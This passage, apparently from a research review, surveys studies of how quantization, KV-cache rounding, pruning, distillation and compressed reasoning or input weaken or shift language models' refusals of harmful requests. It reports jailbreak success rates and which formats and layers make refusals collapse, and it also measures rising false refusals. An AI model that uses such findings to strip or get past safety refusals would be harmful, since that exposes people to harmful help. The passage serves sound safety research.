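A change in wording can also make a model look less safe than it is. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) describes a test of Qwen2.5-3B in which the software discarded most of what the model had stored about earlier tokens. Across 200 harmful requests, the share of replies containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 99% to 79%, but the share that a trained classifier labeled as refusals fell only from 99.5% to 97.5%. Most of the replies that dropped out of the phrase count still gave no harmful help. Wording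 cannot explain all the losses Kadadekar reported, because the judge also found changes of more than 50 points.

### Small shifts in opposite directions

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether rounding errors affect refusal differently from any other disturbance of the same size. Kaya ran two kinds of test on three models with three to four billion weights each. In one, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and recorded whether the model continued with harmful content. In the other, the model wrote its whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts.

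Before looking at 4-bit versions, Kaya measured how much an 8-bit version differed from the original. This served as a control because 8-bit rounding is so fine that it barely affects how well a model predicts text. The table gives results for the test with a supplied opening. A positive shift means more harmful replies.

| Model | 8-bit: labels changed | 8-bit: net shift, points | 4-bit: labels changed | 4-bit: net shift, points |
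|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

Eight-bit rounding changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of requests, but about as many replies became safer as became harmful. Running the same unquantized model twice gave identical text, so random variation between runs did not cause these changes. A tiny change in the weights can alter an early token, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. Refusals lost after compression are therefore weak evidence of damage unless the experimenter also counts the refusals gained.

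Only Qwen2.5-3B had a clear net shift at 4 bits in this test, with harmful replies rising from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya's own labels of 400 pairs of replies suggest a larger increase, of 19.4 points, but with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The judge missed many harmful replies that were cut off at the length limit, which probably explains much of the difference.

On the jailbreak prompts, the clear shift was in a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, and went in the opposite direction. Its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after 4-bit quantization. But it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Quantization seems to have made it more likely to refuse requests because of that style.

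#### Artificial errors of the same size

Kaya then created artificial versions of both models with errors of the same size as real rounding errors. A mirrored version reverses the sign of each error, so if 4-bit rounding changes a weight from 0.12 to 0.10, the mirrored version uses 0.14. Another version shuffles the errors among the weights in a small group, and a third replaces them with random noise. If refusal depended only on the size of the errors, all of these versions should behave alike.

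| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Mirrored errors | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

The random versions averaged close to zero, and the mirrored errors pushed each model the other way, although neither mirrored result was statistically significant on its own. The effect also grew with the size of the real error. At half the error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, while its ability to predict text had barely changed. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the specific pattern of rounding errors. But the six artificial versions of Llama varied widely, from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions alone averaged about half the real shift.

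Like Kadadekar, Kaya found that shifts along the refusal direction were an unreliable sign of changes in behaviour. Real rounding errors moved both models' internal states along that direction as expected, but several other versions moved Qwen's nearly as far without changing its behaviour. In Llama, the version with doubled errors changed behaviour the most, but it moved the internal states the opposite way from what was expected.

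### How both audits can be right

Both audits tested Llama-3.2-3B, and their results appear to contradict each other. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ cut the model's refusal rate by more than 20 points. Kaya found no clear change with AWQ and 5.2 points less compliance with GPTQ.

One likely reason is that two copies with the same label can contain different rounding errors. AWQ and GPTQ choose the stored numbers partly from sample text, and the results also depend on the software and its settings. Reversing the signs of the rounding errors reverses their effect on the model, so two copies of one model at the same precision could shift in opposite directions.

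The audits also used different requests and measured different outcomes. Kadadekar used plainly harmful requests, most of which a safety-trained model refuses, so the refusal rate has far more room to fall than to rise. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with almost half of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, so its compliance rate had room to move either way. Kadadekar counted refusals, while Kaya counted replies that did what the user asked. A model that stops refusing but writes something useless would therefore look worse in Kadadekar's audit than in Kaya's.

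Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models, and Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two models tested with it. But Kaya's labels still changed on 15.8% of requests for one model and 11.5% for the other. If the lost refusals were mainly of rare harms, neither audit's average would show the loss.

Other evidence also suggests that heavy losses are the exception. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) covers nine models at three levels of precision and six sampling temperatures, which set how randomly the software picks each token. Four-bit quantization with AWQ left the rate of successful attacks unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. If this model's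 refusals were close to failing before quantization, a small disturbance could have overturned many of them.

Higher temperatures made vulnerable models much less consistent. Prasad and Pal's measure of how often decisions flip reached 53.0% at the highest temperature, even where the average attack success rate changed little. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects. *The Instability of Safety*, by Larsen, tested four models without compression on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For between 18% and 28% of the requests, the models refused under some settings and complied under others. A researcher who samples one reply before compression and one after could easily mistake this instability for damage caused by compression.

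Some technical changes can flip a model's decisions even without random sampling. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared quantization with changes such as restarting the software or using a different program to run the model, using two models that make simple choices. Two 4-bit formats flipped at least 5 percentage points more decisions than any of these changes. Eight-bit formats flipped only about 1 to 2 points more than a restart. A study of rare harms would need a similar baseline because it would often have to interpret the loss of only a few refusals.

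### Rounding what the model remembers of the request

Most audits round a model's weights, but developers can also round the key-value cache, which stores information about earlier tokens. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes later tokens, the keys determine how much attention each earlier token receives, and the values supply the information. The cache keeps both in memory so that the software needn't compute them again. Rounding the cache saves memory in long conversations without changing the weights.

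Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this in 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance:

conditional flip rate = (requests refused before and answered after) / (requests refused before).

At the same precision, some models lost far more of their refusals than others. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals of AdvBench requests, Mistral-7B lost 15.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits, so a model that looks safe at one precision can fail at the next lower one.

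These figures combine two kinds of failure. Qwen's perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold with a 6-bit cache, so it lost its refusals along with most other abilities. Mistral's perplexity rose only 3% at 4 bits, so its smaller loss of refusals is better evidence of specific damage to refusal. The conditional flip rate also does not count answers that turned into refusals. This matters little for Llama, because the original model refused 484 of the 520 requests and only 36 could have changed from answers to refusals, but it matters more for a model that often complies.

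When quantized to 2 bits, some models lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused on XSTest, while its false refusals rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. Li and Harris saw a similar result when they deleted a quarter of Llama's layers, although quantization removed no layers.

#### Which layers were most sensitive?

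Xu and colleagues also rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the others at full precision. This directly tests whether compressing the late layers hurts refusal most. The table numbers layers from zero.

| Model | Number of layers | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost by rounding it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1 | 5.4% |
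| Mistral-7B | 32 | 3 | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 3 | 19.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 14 | 8.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32 | 12 | 19.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 31 | 23.5% |

The most sensitive layer was among the first four in five of these eight models, and it was past the middle only in Yi. Keeping just Qwen's first two layers at full precision cut its loss with a 4-bit cache from 90.3% to 1.9%. These results count against the first half of P3, the claim that compression mainly damages late computation.

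An error in an early layer affects every layer after it, whereas an error near the top affects only a few, so one would expect early layers to be somewhat more sensitive. These results therefore do not mean that models decide to refuse in their first layers. But if a hypothesis depends on special damage to late layers, that damage has to outweigh this effect, and in most of these models it does not.

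Most of the damage came from rounding the keys rather than the values. The model may therefore have attended to the wrong parts of the request, which fits Li and Harris's finding that skipping layers did the most harm during prompt processing. In some models, much of the damage came from using one scale for many channels (a channel is one of the numbers in a key or value vector). A channel with very large values can then cause small values in the others to be rounded to zero, just as a single large weight can. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut Gemma's loss at 2 bits from about 92% to 2.7%. This helped less reliably in Llama and Phi, apparently because their refusals depended on information spread over more layers or held in the same channels as the large values.

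Even with an 8-bit cache, the loss of refusals depended on the number format. In vLLM, a popular program for serving models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit rounding. The first two formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range of sizes, so they represent each number less precisely.

### Weight pruning and the text used to choose the weights

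Weight pruning gives a developer more control over what a model loses, because someone has to decide which weights to remove. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest. Wanda, a popular alternative, also considers how strongly a weight's input is active on sample text. It scores each weight as

S(i, j) = |W(i, j)| · ‖X(j)‖,

where W(i, j) is the weight on input j and ‖X(j)‖ is the size of that input over the whole sample. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 2 scores 0.2. Wanda would remove the first weight before the second, although it is five times as large. As with quantization, topics missing from the sample text are therefore at risk.

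Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned half the weights of two Llama models using two sample texts. One contained harmful instructions and the model's refusals, and the other contained ordinary instructions with safety-related prompts removed. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if the reply contained no typical refusal phrase. An adversarial suffix is text added to a request to get around refusals.

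| Version | Similarity to original refusal direction | Answered, plain requests | Answered, adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, sample with refusals | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, ordinary sample | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, sample with refusals | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |
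| Wanda, ordinary sample | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |

The plain requests lacked the formatting that marks a user's turn, which is probably why the original Llama 2 answered more of them than of the requests with suffixes.

Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. Quantization with AWQ or an 8-bit method left that direction almost unchanged, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99, while pruning moved it. They argue that this difference explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

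The pruning study's own figures do not support explaining the loss of refusals simply by how far the refusal direction moved. In both Llama models, Wanda moved the direction further when the sample text contained refusals, yet those versions answered fewer harmful requests. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret, because in most of the pruned models the most effective direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original. Kadadekar found large losses of refusal in quantized models whose direction had barely moved, so a preserved direction does not guarantee safety. The direction alone does not show how far a particular request will shift the model's activations along it.

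The sample text seems to have mattered more. On requests with suffixes, pruning with ordinary text produced roughly two to three times as many answers as pruning with refusals. For rare harms, this suggests that even a sample full of refusals may preserve refusals mainly for the harms it contains. The sample's refusals and the test requests both came from AdvBench, so the experiment does not show whether the protection would extend to a harm outside the sample.

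#### Pruning that increases refusal

Removing weights can also make a model refuse more. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, adapted Wanda's score to find weights that were much more active while a model wrote unsafe replies than while it wrote safe ones. They removed a few of these weights at a time until about 3% were gone. Mistral-7B, whose original safety training was fairly weak, changed as follows:

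| Version | Unsafe responses | False refusals | General quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% of weights removed in a single step | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Weights removed in repeated, targeted steps | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The targeted version refused 93.2% of the harmful requests, up from 55.7%. Much of this gain came from greater general caution, since false refusals doubled. False refusals rose less in two larger Mistral models. In the largest, unsafe responses fell from 15.8% to 3.83%, and false refusals rose from 16.3% to 24.3%.

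These results match those of Orgad and colleagues, who removed small sets of weights and found that some mattered for refusing and others for producing harmful answers. Pruning can increase or reduce refusal, depending on which weights it removes. Ordinary pruning methods don't target either kind, so their effect on refusal is incidental and depends on the method and the sample text.

### The refusal margin

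The refusal margin, m, is the model's score for refusing a particular request minus its score for complying, so the model refuses if m is above zero. One way to measure m is to divide the probability of a refusing first token by the probability of a complying one and take the natural logarithm. If those probabilities are 60% and 40%, m is about 0.4. If they are 95% and 5%, it is about 2.9.

Suppose that compression adds a disturbance to m, and that the disturbance follows a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ. A refusal flips when the disturbance pushes the margin below zero, which happens with probability

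P(flip) = Φ(−(m + μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A negative μ means that compression pushes the model towards compliance on average. With σ = 1, a firm refusal and a weak one compare as follows:

| Average push | Firm refusal, m = 4 | Weak refusal, m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal, μ = 1 | less than 0.001% | 0.6% |
| None, μ = 0 | 0.003% | 6.7% |
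| Towards compliance, μ = −1 | 0.1% | 31% |

The same compression rarely overturns a firm refusal but overturns almost a third of weak ones, even if both depend on the same layers. Refusals of rare harms might therefore fail first because their margins are thin, which is an alternative explanation to P1.

The formula also accounts for labels that change without a net shift. Take 100 requests that a model refuses with a margin of 0.5 and 100 that it answers with a margin of −0.5. With σ = 1 and no average push (μ = 0), the judge's labels change on about 31 requests in each group, but the model still refuses half of the 200, as in Kaya's 8-bit control. If μ is −0.5 instead, about 50 refusals become compliance and only 16 compliant answers become refusals, so the share of requests answered rises from 50% to 67%. In these terms, 4-bit rounding gave Qwen2.5-3B a negative μ in one test and Llama-3.2-3B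 a positive μ in the other.

#### How well the formula predicts flips

Tests outside refusal support the idea that quantization mainly flips decisions with small margins. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning, and defined the margin as the difference between two replies' scores. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of the flipped decisions had an original margin below 2σ. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) used the same kind of curve to predict flip rates in models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The predicted and observed rates differed by less than one percentage point on average. About half of the nearly tied choices flipped.

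The formula can fail when a language model acts as a judge and writes its decision as text. *The Vulnerability Window* reports a predicted flip rate of 23.6% for one version of Qwen2.5-3B, but the observed rate was 37.6% because the model flipped some decisions with margins of three to five units. Refusals by chat models may be more like these written judgements than like a reward model's scores.

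In the most relevant experiment, Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) measured margins at the first token of a reply and compared real 4-bit rounding errors with random noise in the weights. The noise model predicted too few flips, but the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. This supports the ranking that the margin gives, though not the exact probabilities.

Random noise is a poor substitute for rounding in other tasks too. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested two small models on multiple-choice questions after either 4-bit rounding or random errors of the same size. The smaller model was 3.4 points less accurate with rounding than with random errors, while the larger one was 11.9 points more accurate. A second set of random errors gave noticeably different results from the first, so comparing rounding with only one set can mislead.

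Zekun Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposed a different account in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. By Kaya's summary, their study of 16 models found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes the shrinkage as roughly linear, which can be written as

m′ = c · m + b,

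with c between 0 and 1. If b is zero, every margin gets smaller but none changes sign, so the model's most likely choice stays the same. With c = 0.6 and b = −1, a margin of 4 becomes 1.4, while a margin of 1.5 becomes −0.1 and the refusal fails. On this account, shrinkage brings refusals closer to failure, and then a push towards compliance or some remaining noise overturns the weakest. If c also differed between topics, rare harms might fail first even with the same original margins, so thin margins need not be the whole explanation.

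### Do rare harms have thinner margins?

None of these experiments compared the margins of rare and common harms. Refusal rates give some indirect evidence. Models refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages and somewhat less often in technical wording, which suggests that many of the remaining refusals in those groups have small margins. But a refusal rate only shows what share of the margins are above zero. A model could refuse 90% of the requests in each of two groups and have much larger margins in one of them.

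If margins vary similarly within each group, a lower refusal rate implies greater vulnerability to compression. Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the original model refuses 95% of common harmful requests and 60% of rare ones. The average margins are then about 1.64 and 0.25. If compression lowers every margin by 0.5, the refusal rates fall to 87% and 40%. The model keeps 92% of its original refusals of common harms but only 67% of its refusals of rare ones.

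Lower retention for rare harms therefore does not by itself show that compression damages rare knowledge more, because in this example the damage was the same for every request. To distinguish greater damage from thinner margins, an experimenter would have to compare rare and common requests that the original model refused by the same margin. If the rare refusals still failed more often, thin margins could not explain the difference.

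The closest available results concern the severity of harms rather than their rarity. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) contains 56 requests, one for each combination of seven topics and eight levels of severity. Human reviewers found that Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, complied with 19 of them (33.9%) when asked directly. After 4-bit quantization, it complied with 25 (44.6%) with AWQ and 22 (39.3%) with GPTQ. These increases could easily be due to chance.

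Some of the more complex jailbreaks became less effective after quantization. One method succeeded on 92.9% of requests against the original model and 66.1% against the AWQ version. Attacks that the researchers developed against the original model and reused on the quantized models also became much less effective, possibly because they depend on fine details of the original weights. Belkhiter and colleagues report that compliance generally fell as severity rose, and that this pattern was clearer in the AWQ model. This would be consistent with firmer refusals of the most serious requests, but it is weak evidence because there were only seven requests at each severity level. Severe requests are also not necessarily rare.

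*Silent Alarm* describes a protocol that uses a model's internal states to identify which types of dangerous scenario the model recognises differently after quantization, the direction of each change and the layers where it occurs. If researchers grouped the scenarios by how often their topics appear in training text, they could check whether recognition of rare dangers weakens more than recognition of common ones. They would still have to measure refusals separately.

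Refusal margins probably vary widely among rare harms. Heavy safety training may make refusals about catastrophic weapons firm, while a refusal about an obscure poison with an unfamiliar name may be weak. Compression could overturn the poison refusal long before the weapons refusal.

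## Refusal in distilled models and in models trained on shortened text

Pruning and quantization damage a model that already refuses. A distilled student may fail to refuse because the teacher outputs it was trained on did not teach it to, or because the training weakened refusals it already had. Distilled models are often less safe than their teachers or the models they started from. However, the loss of safety does not correlate with the number of layers, and none of the measurements shows that refusals of rare harms weaken most.

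### What the training rewards

A common form of the distillation loss appears in Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*:

L = (1 − α) · E[ −log q(y | x) ] + α · E[ D(p ‖ q) ].

Here x is a prompt, y is a reference answer, p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. The first term is the imitation loss that developers also use to teach refusals. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and Budathoki and colleagues used 0.5. Developers who have only the teacher's written replies drop the second term and use those replies as y.

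Both terms are averages over the training prompts. Suppose that on one harmful request the teacher gives a probability of 90% to a refusing first token and 10% to a complying one, while the student gives 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and training reduces it by raising the student's probability of refusing. If the request is not in the training set, the student could drift to 20% refusing and 80% complying without any change in the loss.

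### How often would a rare harm be missing?

If a harm accounts for a share p of the prompts from which a developer draws n at random, the chance that it never appears in the sample is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a harm makes up one prompt in 100,000, the chance that it never appears in a sample of 100,000 prompts is about 37%, and the chance that it appears no more than once is about 74%. The chance that it never appears rises to 86% with 15,000 prompts and falls to 0.03% with 800,000. Out of 50 equally rare harms, a sample of 100,000 prompts would be expected to miss about 18. If the teacher refuses a harm only 60% of the time when it appears, the chance that the student is trained on no refusals of it is about 55% instead of 37%.

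Real training sets are not random samples. A developer can add refusals deliberately, or distil only mathematics and leave out harmful requests entirely. More importantly, the student may refuse harms that are absent from the sample by generalising from refusals of common ones. This is plausible if refusals share much of their mechanism, as the experiments on refusal weights suggest. Many students have also had safety training before distillation.

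### Students that never saw a harmful request

Budathoki and colleagues tested zero coverage by distilling three small models that already refused. The teachers were larger models from the same families, and the training data was an instruction set of about 15,000 harmless examples. The students kept their size and all their layers. One version of the training text contained the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's (chat format), and another did not (plain format). The table gives unsafe-response rates on HarmBench, with every model tested in chat format.

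| Student | Before training | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in chat format made all three students less safe, although none had lost a layer. Gaps in the training data cannot fully explain this, because both distilled versions were trained on the same harmless examples and the format made a large difference. The students also still refused most plainly harmful requests, with unsafe-response rates of at most 5.9% on AdvBench after distillation.

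Ordinary fine-tuning, without a teacher, did as much damage as distillation to Qwen on HarmBench and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where Gemma's unsafe-response rate rose from 16.0% to 53.2% with fine-tuning and to 51.4% with distillation. Only the Llama student did much worse with distillation than with fine-tuning. Much of the apparent damage from distillation may therefore come from further training on text without refusals. Similarly, healing a pruned model without safety data halved its refusals.

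Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, made a similar comparison with multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, where the right response is sometimes to decline to pick a person. Distillation preserved fewer of the original model's correct abstentions than fine-tuning on the same prompts did, but the gap was only a few percentage points and appeared only in models that abstained reliably to begin with. Just rerunning an original model with different random seeds turned 10% to 27% of its abstentions into stereotyped answers. The same kind of noise complicates tests of quantized models.

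#### Traces of the teacher in harmless answers

A teacher can influence a student's behaviour even through answers that have nothing to do with safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harm to people when pursuing a goal and one to avoid it. They then trained students on each version's correct answers to the same science questions. In tests that set a business goal against human safety, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. Excluding the roughly 2% of tokens on which the teachers disagreed reduced this gap by 29% in the Qwen student and by 59% in a Granite model.

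This seems to weaken the coverage argument, since the students learned caution from data that contained no examples of it. However, the effect did not carry over consistently to refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. That result is hard to interpret because the two teachers had almost the same unsafe-response rates (5.5% and 5.0% on HarmBench), which left hardly any difference in refusal for the students to inherit.

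### Adding refusals to the sample

Adding safety examples to the training data has had mixed results, which suggests that missing examples may not be the main problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that three student models became easier to jailbreak after training on a teacher's safety responses. Training on only the simple refusals lowered jailbreak success by 6.67 points in Llama-3-8B and 1.71 in Qwen3-8B, compared with the models before distillation, but raised it by 6.98 in Gemma-2-2B. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that safety data from a different model family occasionally made a student safer but consistently weakened its reasoning.

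The extra examples can also teach students to abstain when they should answer. In Rath's experiments, adding examples of abstention to as little as 1% of the training data produced students that chose "unknown" on most science questions when that option was offered, even though it was never correct. Without the option, they answered as accurately as the original model. A developer who adds a few refusals of an obscure poison would similarly have to check that the student has not started refusing harmless chemistry questions.

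#### Teachers that explain their refusals

Pathmanathan and Huang (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026) studied training data that covers harm extensively. A teacher model receives a request along with the relevant safety policy, reasons about it in writing, and answers. The student learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without seeing the policy. Across seven teachers and six students, a safety gap remained between teacher and student, and it did not grow or shrink steadily with the teacher's size.

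The students often failed inconsistently. On many of the requests that a student failed in one attempt, it replied safely in more than half of eight attempts. A student that had never learned to refuse a harm should fail nearly every time, so these failures look more like thin refusal margins than missing knowledge. The unsafe replies were also closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before this training. One method chose, from eight replies, the one whose internal state differed most from the earlier model's. This reduced unsafe responses by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but somewhat worsened performance in mathematics and general knowledge.

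Pathmanathan and Huang break down their training data by type of harm, but they don't break down their results the same way. Crime makes up 30.2% of the data, self-harm 3.6% and intellectual property 3.4%. Even the smallest category is thousands of times more common than the harm in the coverage calculation. A category as broad as crime could also include many requests about fraud and none about a particular poison.

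### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-studied distilled models are the six that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated judge to assess each model's written reasoning together with its answer. The table shows the share of responses the judge rated safe on 310 StrongREJECT requests and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The layer counts come from the models' published designs.

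| Model | Layers | StrongREJECT, safe | WildJailbreak, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher), 671 billion weights | 61 | 84.7% | 62.8% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28 | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Student, 7 billion | 28 | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Student, 8 billion | 32 | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| Student, 14 billion | 48 | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| Student, 32 billion | 64 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| Student, 70 billion | 80 | 55.3% | 67.2% |

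Every student was much less safe than its teacher, R1, on StrongREJECT, including the two with more layers. On WildJailbreak the gaps were smaller, and the largest student was slightly safer than R1. Some of these responses contained harmful reasoning but a safe answer, so the figures probably understate how often the models' final answers were refusals.

Comparing R1 with its students cannot isolate the effect of any one difference, because R1 is larger and learned partly by reinforcement learning, while the students only imitated its text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests that such students may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function. Whether the eight-billion-parameter student refused depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning, whereas GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, reached its decision more gradually.

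The 70-billion-parameter student allows a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek built it from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters and layers and had its own safety training. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the student gave fewer safe responses than Llama. The share fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on AirBench, a set of 5,694 requests drawn from regulations and company policies, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on requests to misuse a code interpreter. Retraining must have caused these losses, because neither size nor depth had changed.

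Distillation affects different kinds of refusal differently. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models leaked less private information than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but refused 32.0% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for the instruction-tuned models. The distilled models declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended.

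#### Results by type of harm

On AirBench, the student's results varied widely across the 16 categories. Llama was more than 20 points safer on operational misuse and security risks, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how common these topics were in the training data, so it is unclear whether rarity explains the differences.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared all six students with related undistilled models. The average refusal rate hardly changed, from 60.7% to 59.4%, and harmful replies fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. But refusals of discriminatory requests declined in all six pairs, by about 3 to 9 percentage points, although harmful replies on that topic increased in only one pair. Refusals in the "violation of values" category rose in some pairs and fell in others.

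Only one pair shows how existing refusals changed. According to Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek built the other five students from models without instruction training, but Zhang and colleagues compared them with the instruction-trained versions. In the remaining pair, with 70 billion weights, the overall refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 55.1%, but the rate for discriminatory requests fell from 25.9% to 19.8%. Social stereotypes were among the most common topics in the older safety datasets that Xie and colleagues counted. If DeepSeek's data resembled those datasets, the category whose refusals fell most consistently was a common one, which is mild evidence against the hypothesis.

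### When a model reasons in fewer words

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering, so developers also compress the reasoning. The model then keeps all its layers but runs them fewer times. This might affect refusals of rare harms in particular, since Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning helped models recall rare facts more than popular ones.

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to Qwen3-8B and tested each version on the 400 HarmBench requests. Response length is the average number of tokens per response to those requests.

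| Version | Method | Safe responses | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 68.8% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | retrained towards a length target | 58.8% | 553 |
| L1-Max | retrained towards a length limit | 58.0% | 505 |
| DPO | retrained to prefer short, good answers | 65.0% | 648 |
| TokenSkip | drops less important tokens | 65.3% | 500 |
| BeConcise | instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 880 |

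The two L1 versions lost about 10 points of safety, while TokenSkip lost only 3.5 with equally short responses, so shortening alone does not explain the L1 losses. The instruction to be concise reduced safety by almost 6 points even though responses to these requests became longer.

Zeng and colleagues class TokenSkip as training-free, but its original version fine-tunes the model on shortened reasoning, so the distinction between retraining a model and only cutting its reasoning is slightly unclear. Retraining can also raise or lower the share of safe responses. DPO raised it from 71.5% to 82.2% in a related DeepSeek model, while O1-Pruned, which despite its name retrains a model to reason more briefly, lowered it from 64.2% to 54.2% in QwQ-32B. The effect seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on how much reasoning it removes.

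When Jiang and colleagues made R1 and the models distilled from it skip their reasoning, without any retraining, the models gave more safe responses than they did with normal reasoning. Part of this improvement arises because a model that writes no reasoning cannot write harmful reasoning. Forcing the models to reason for longer also made them safer, so refusal does not simply rise or fall with the amount of reasoning. Neither study reports results for rare harms, where a model might need the written steps to work out what an unfamiliar substance does.

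### When the request itself is compressed

Another way to save computation is to shorten the input. A separate network, the encoder, turns a long text into a smaller set of vectors, and the language model reads those instead of the original tokens. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed entire user requests in this way, using two encoder designs called ICAE and ARC. Refusal of harmful requests fell in all four models:

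| Model and encoder | AdvBench, original text | AdvBench, compressed | HarmBench, original text | HarmBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.7% | 20.4% | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 99.6% | 91.0% | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 42.9% | 31.5% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 93.5% | 70.2% | 84.0% | 47.5% |

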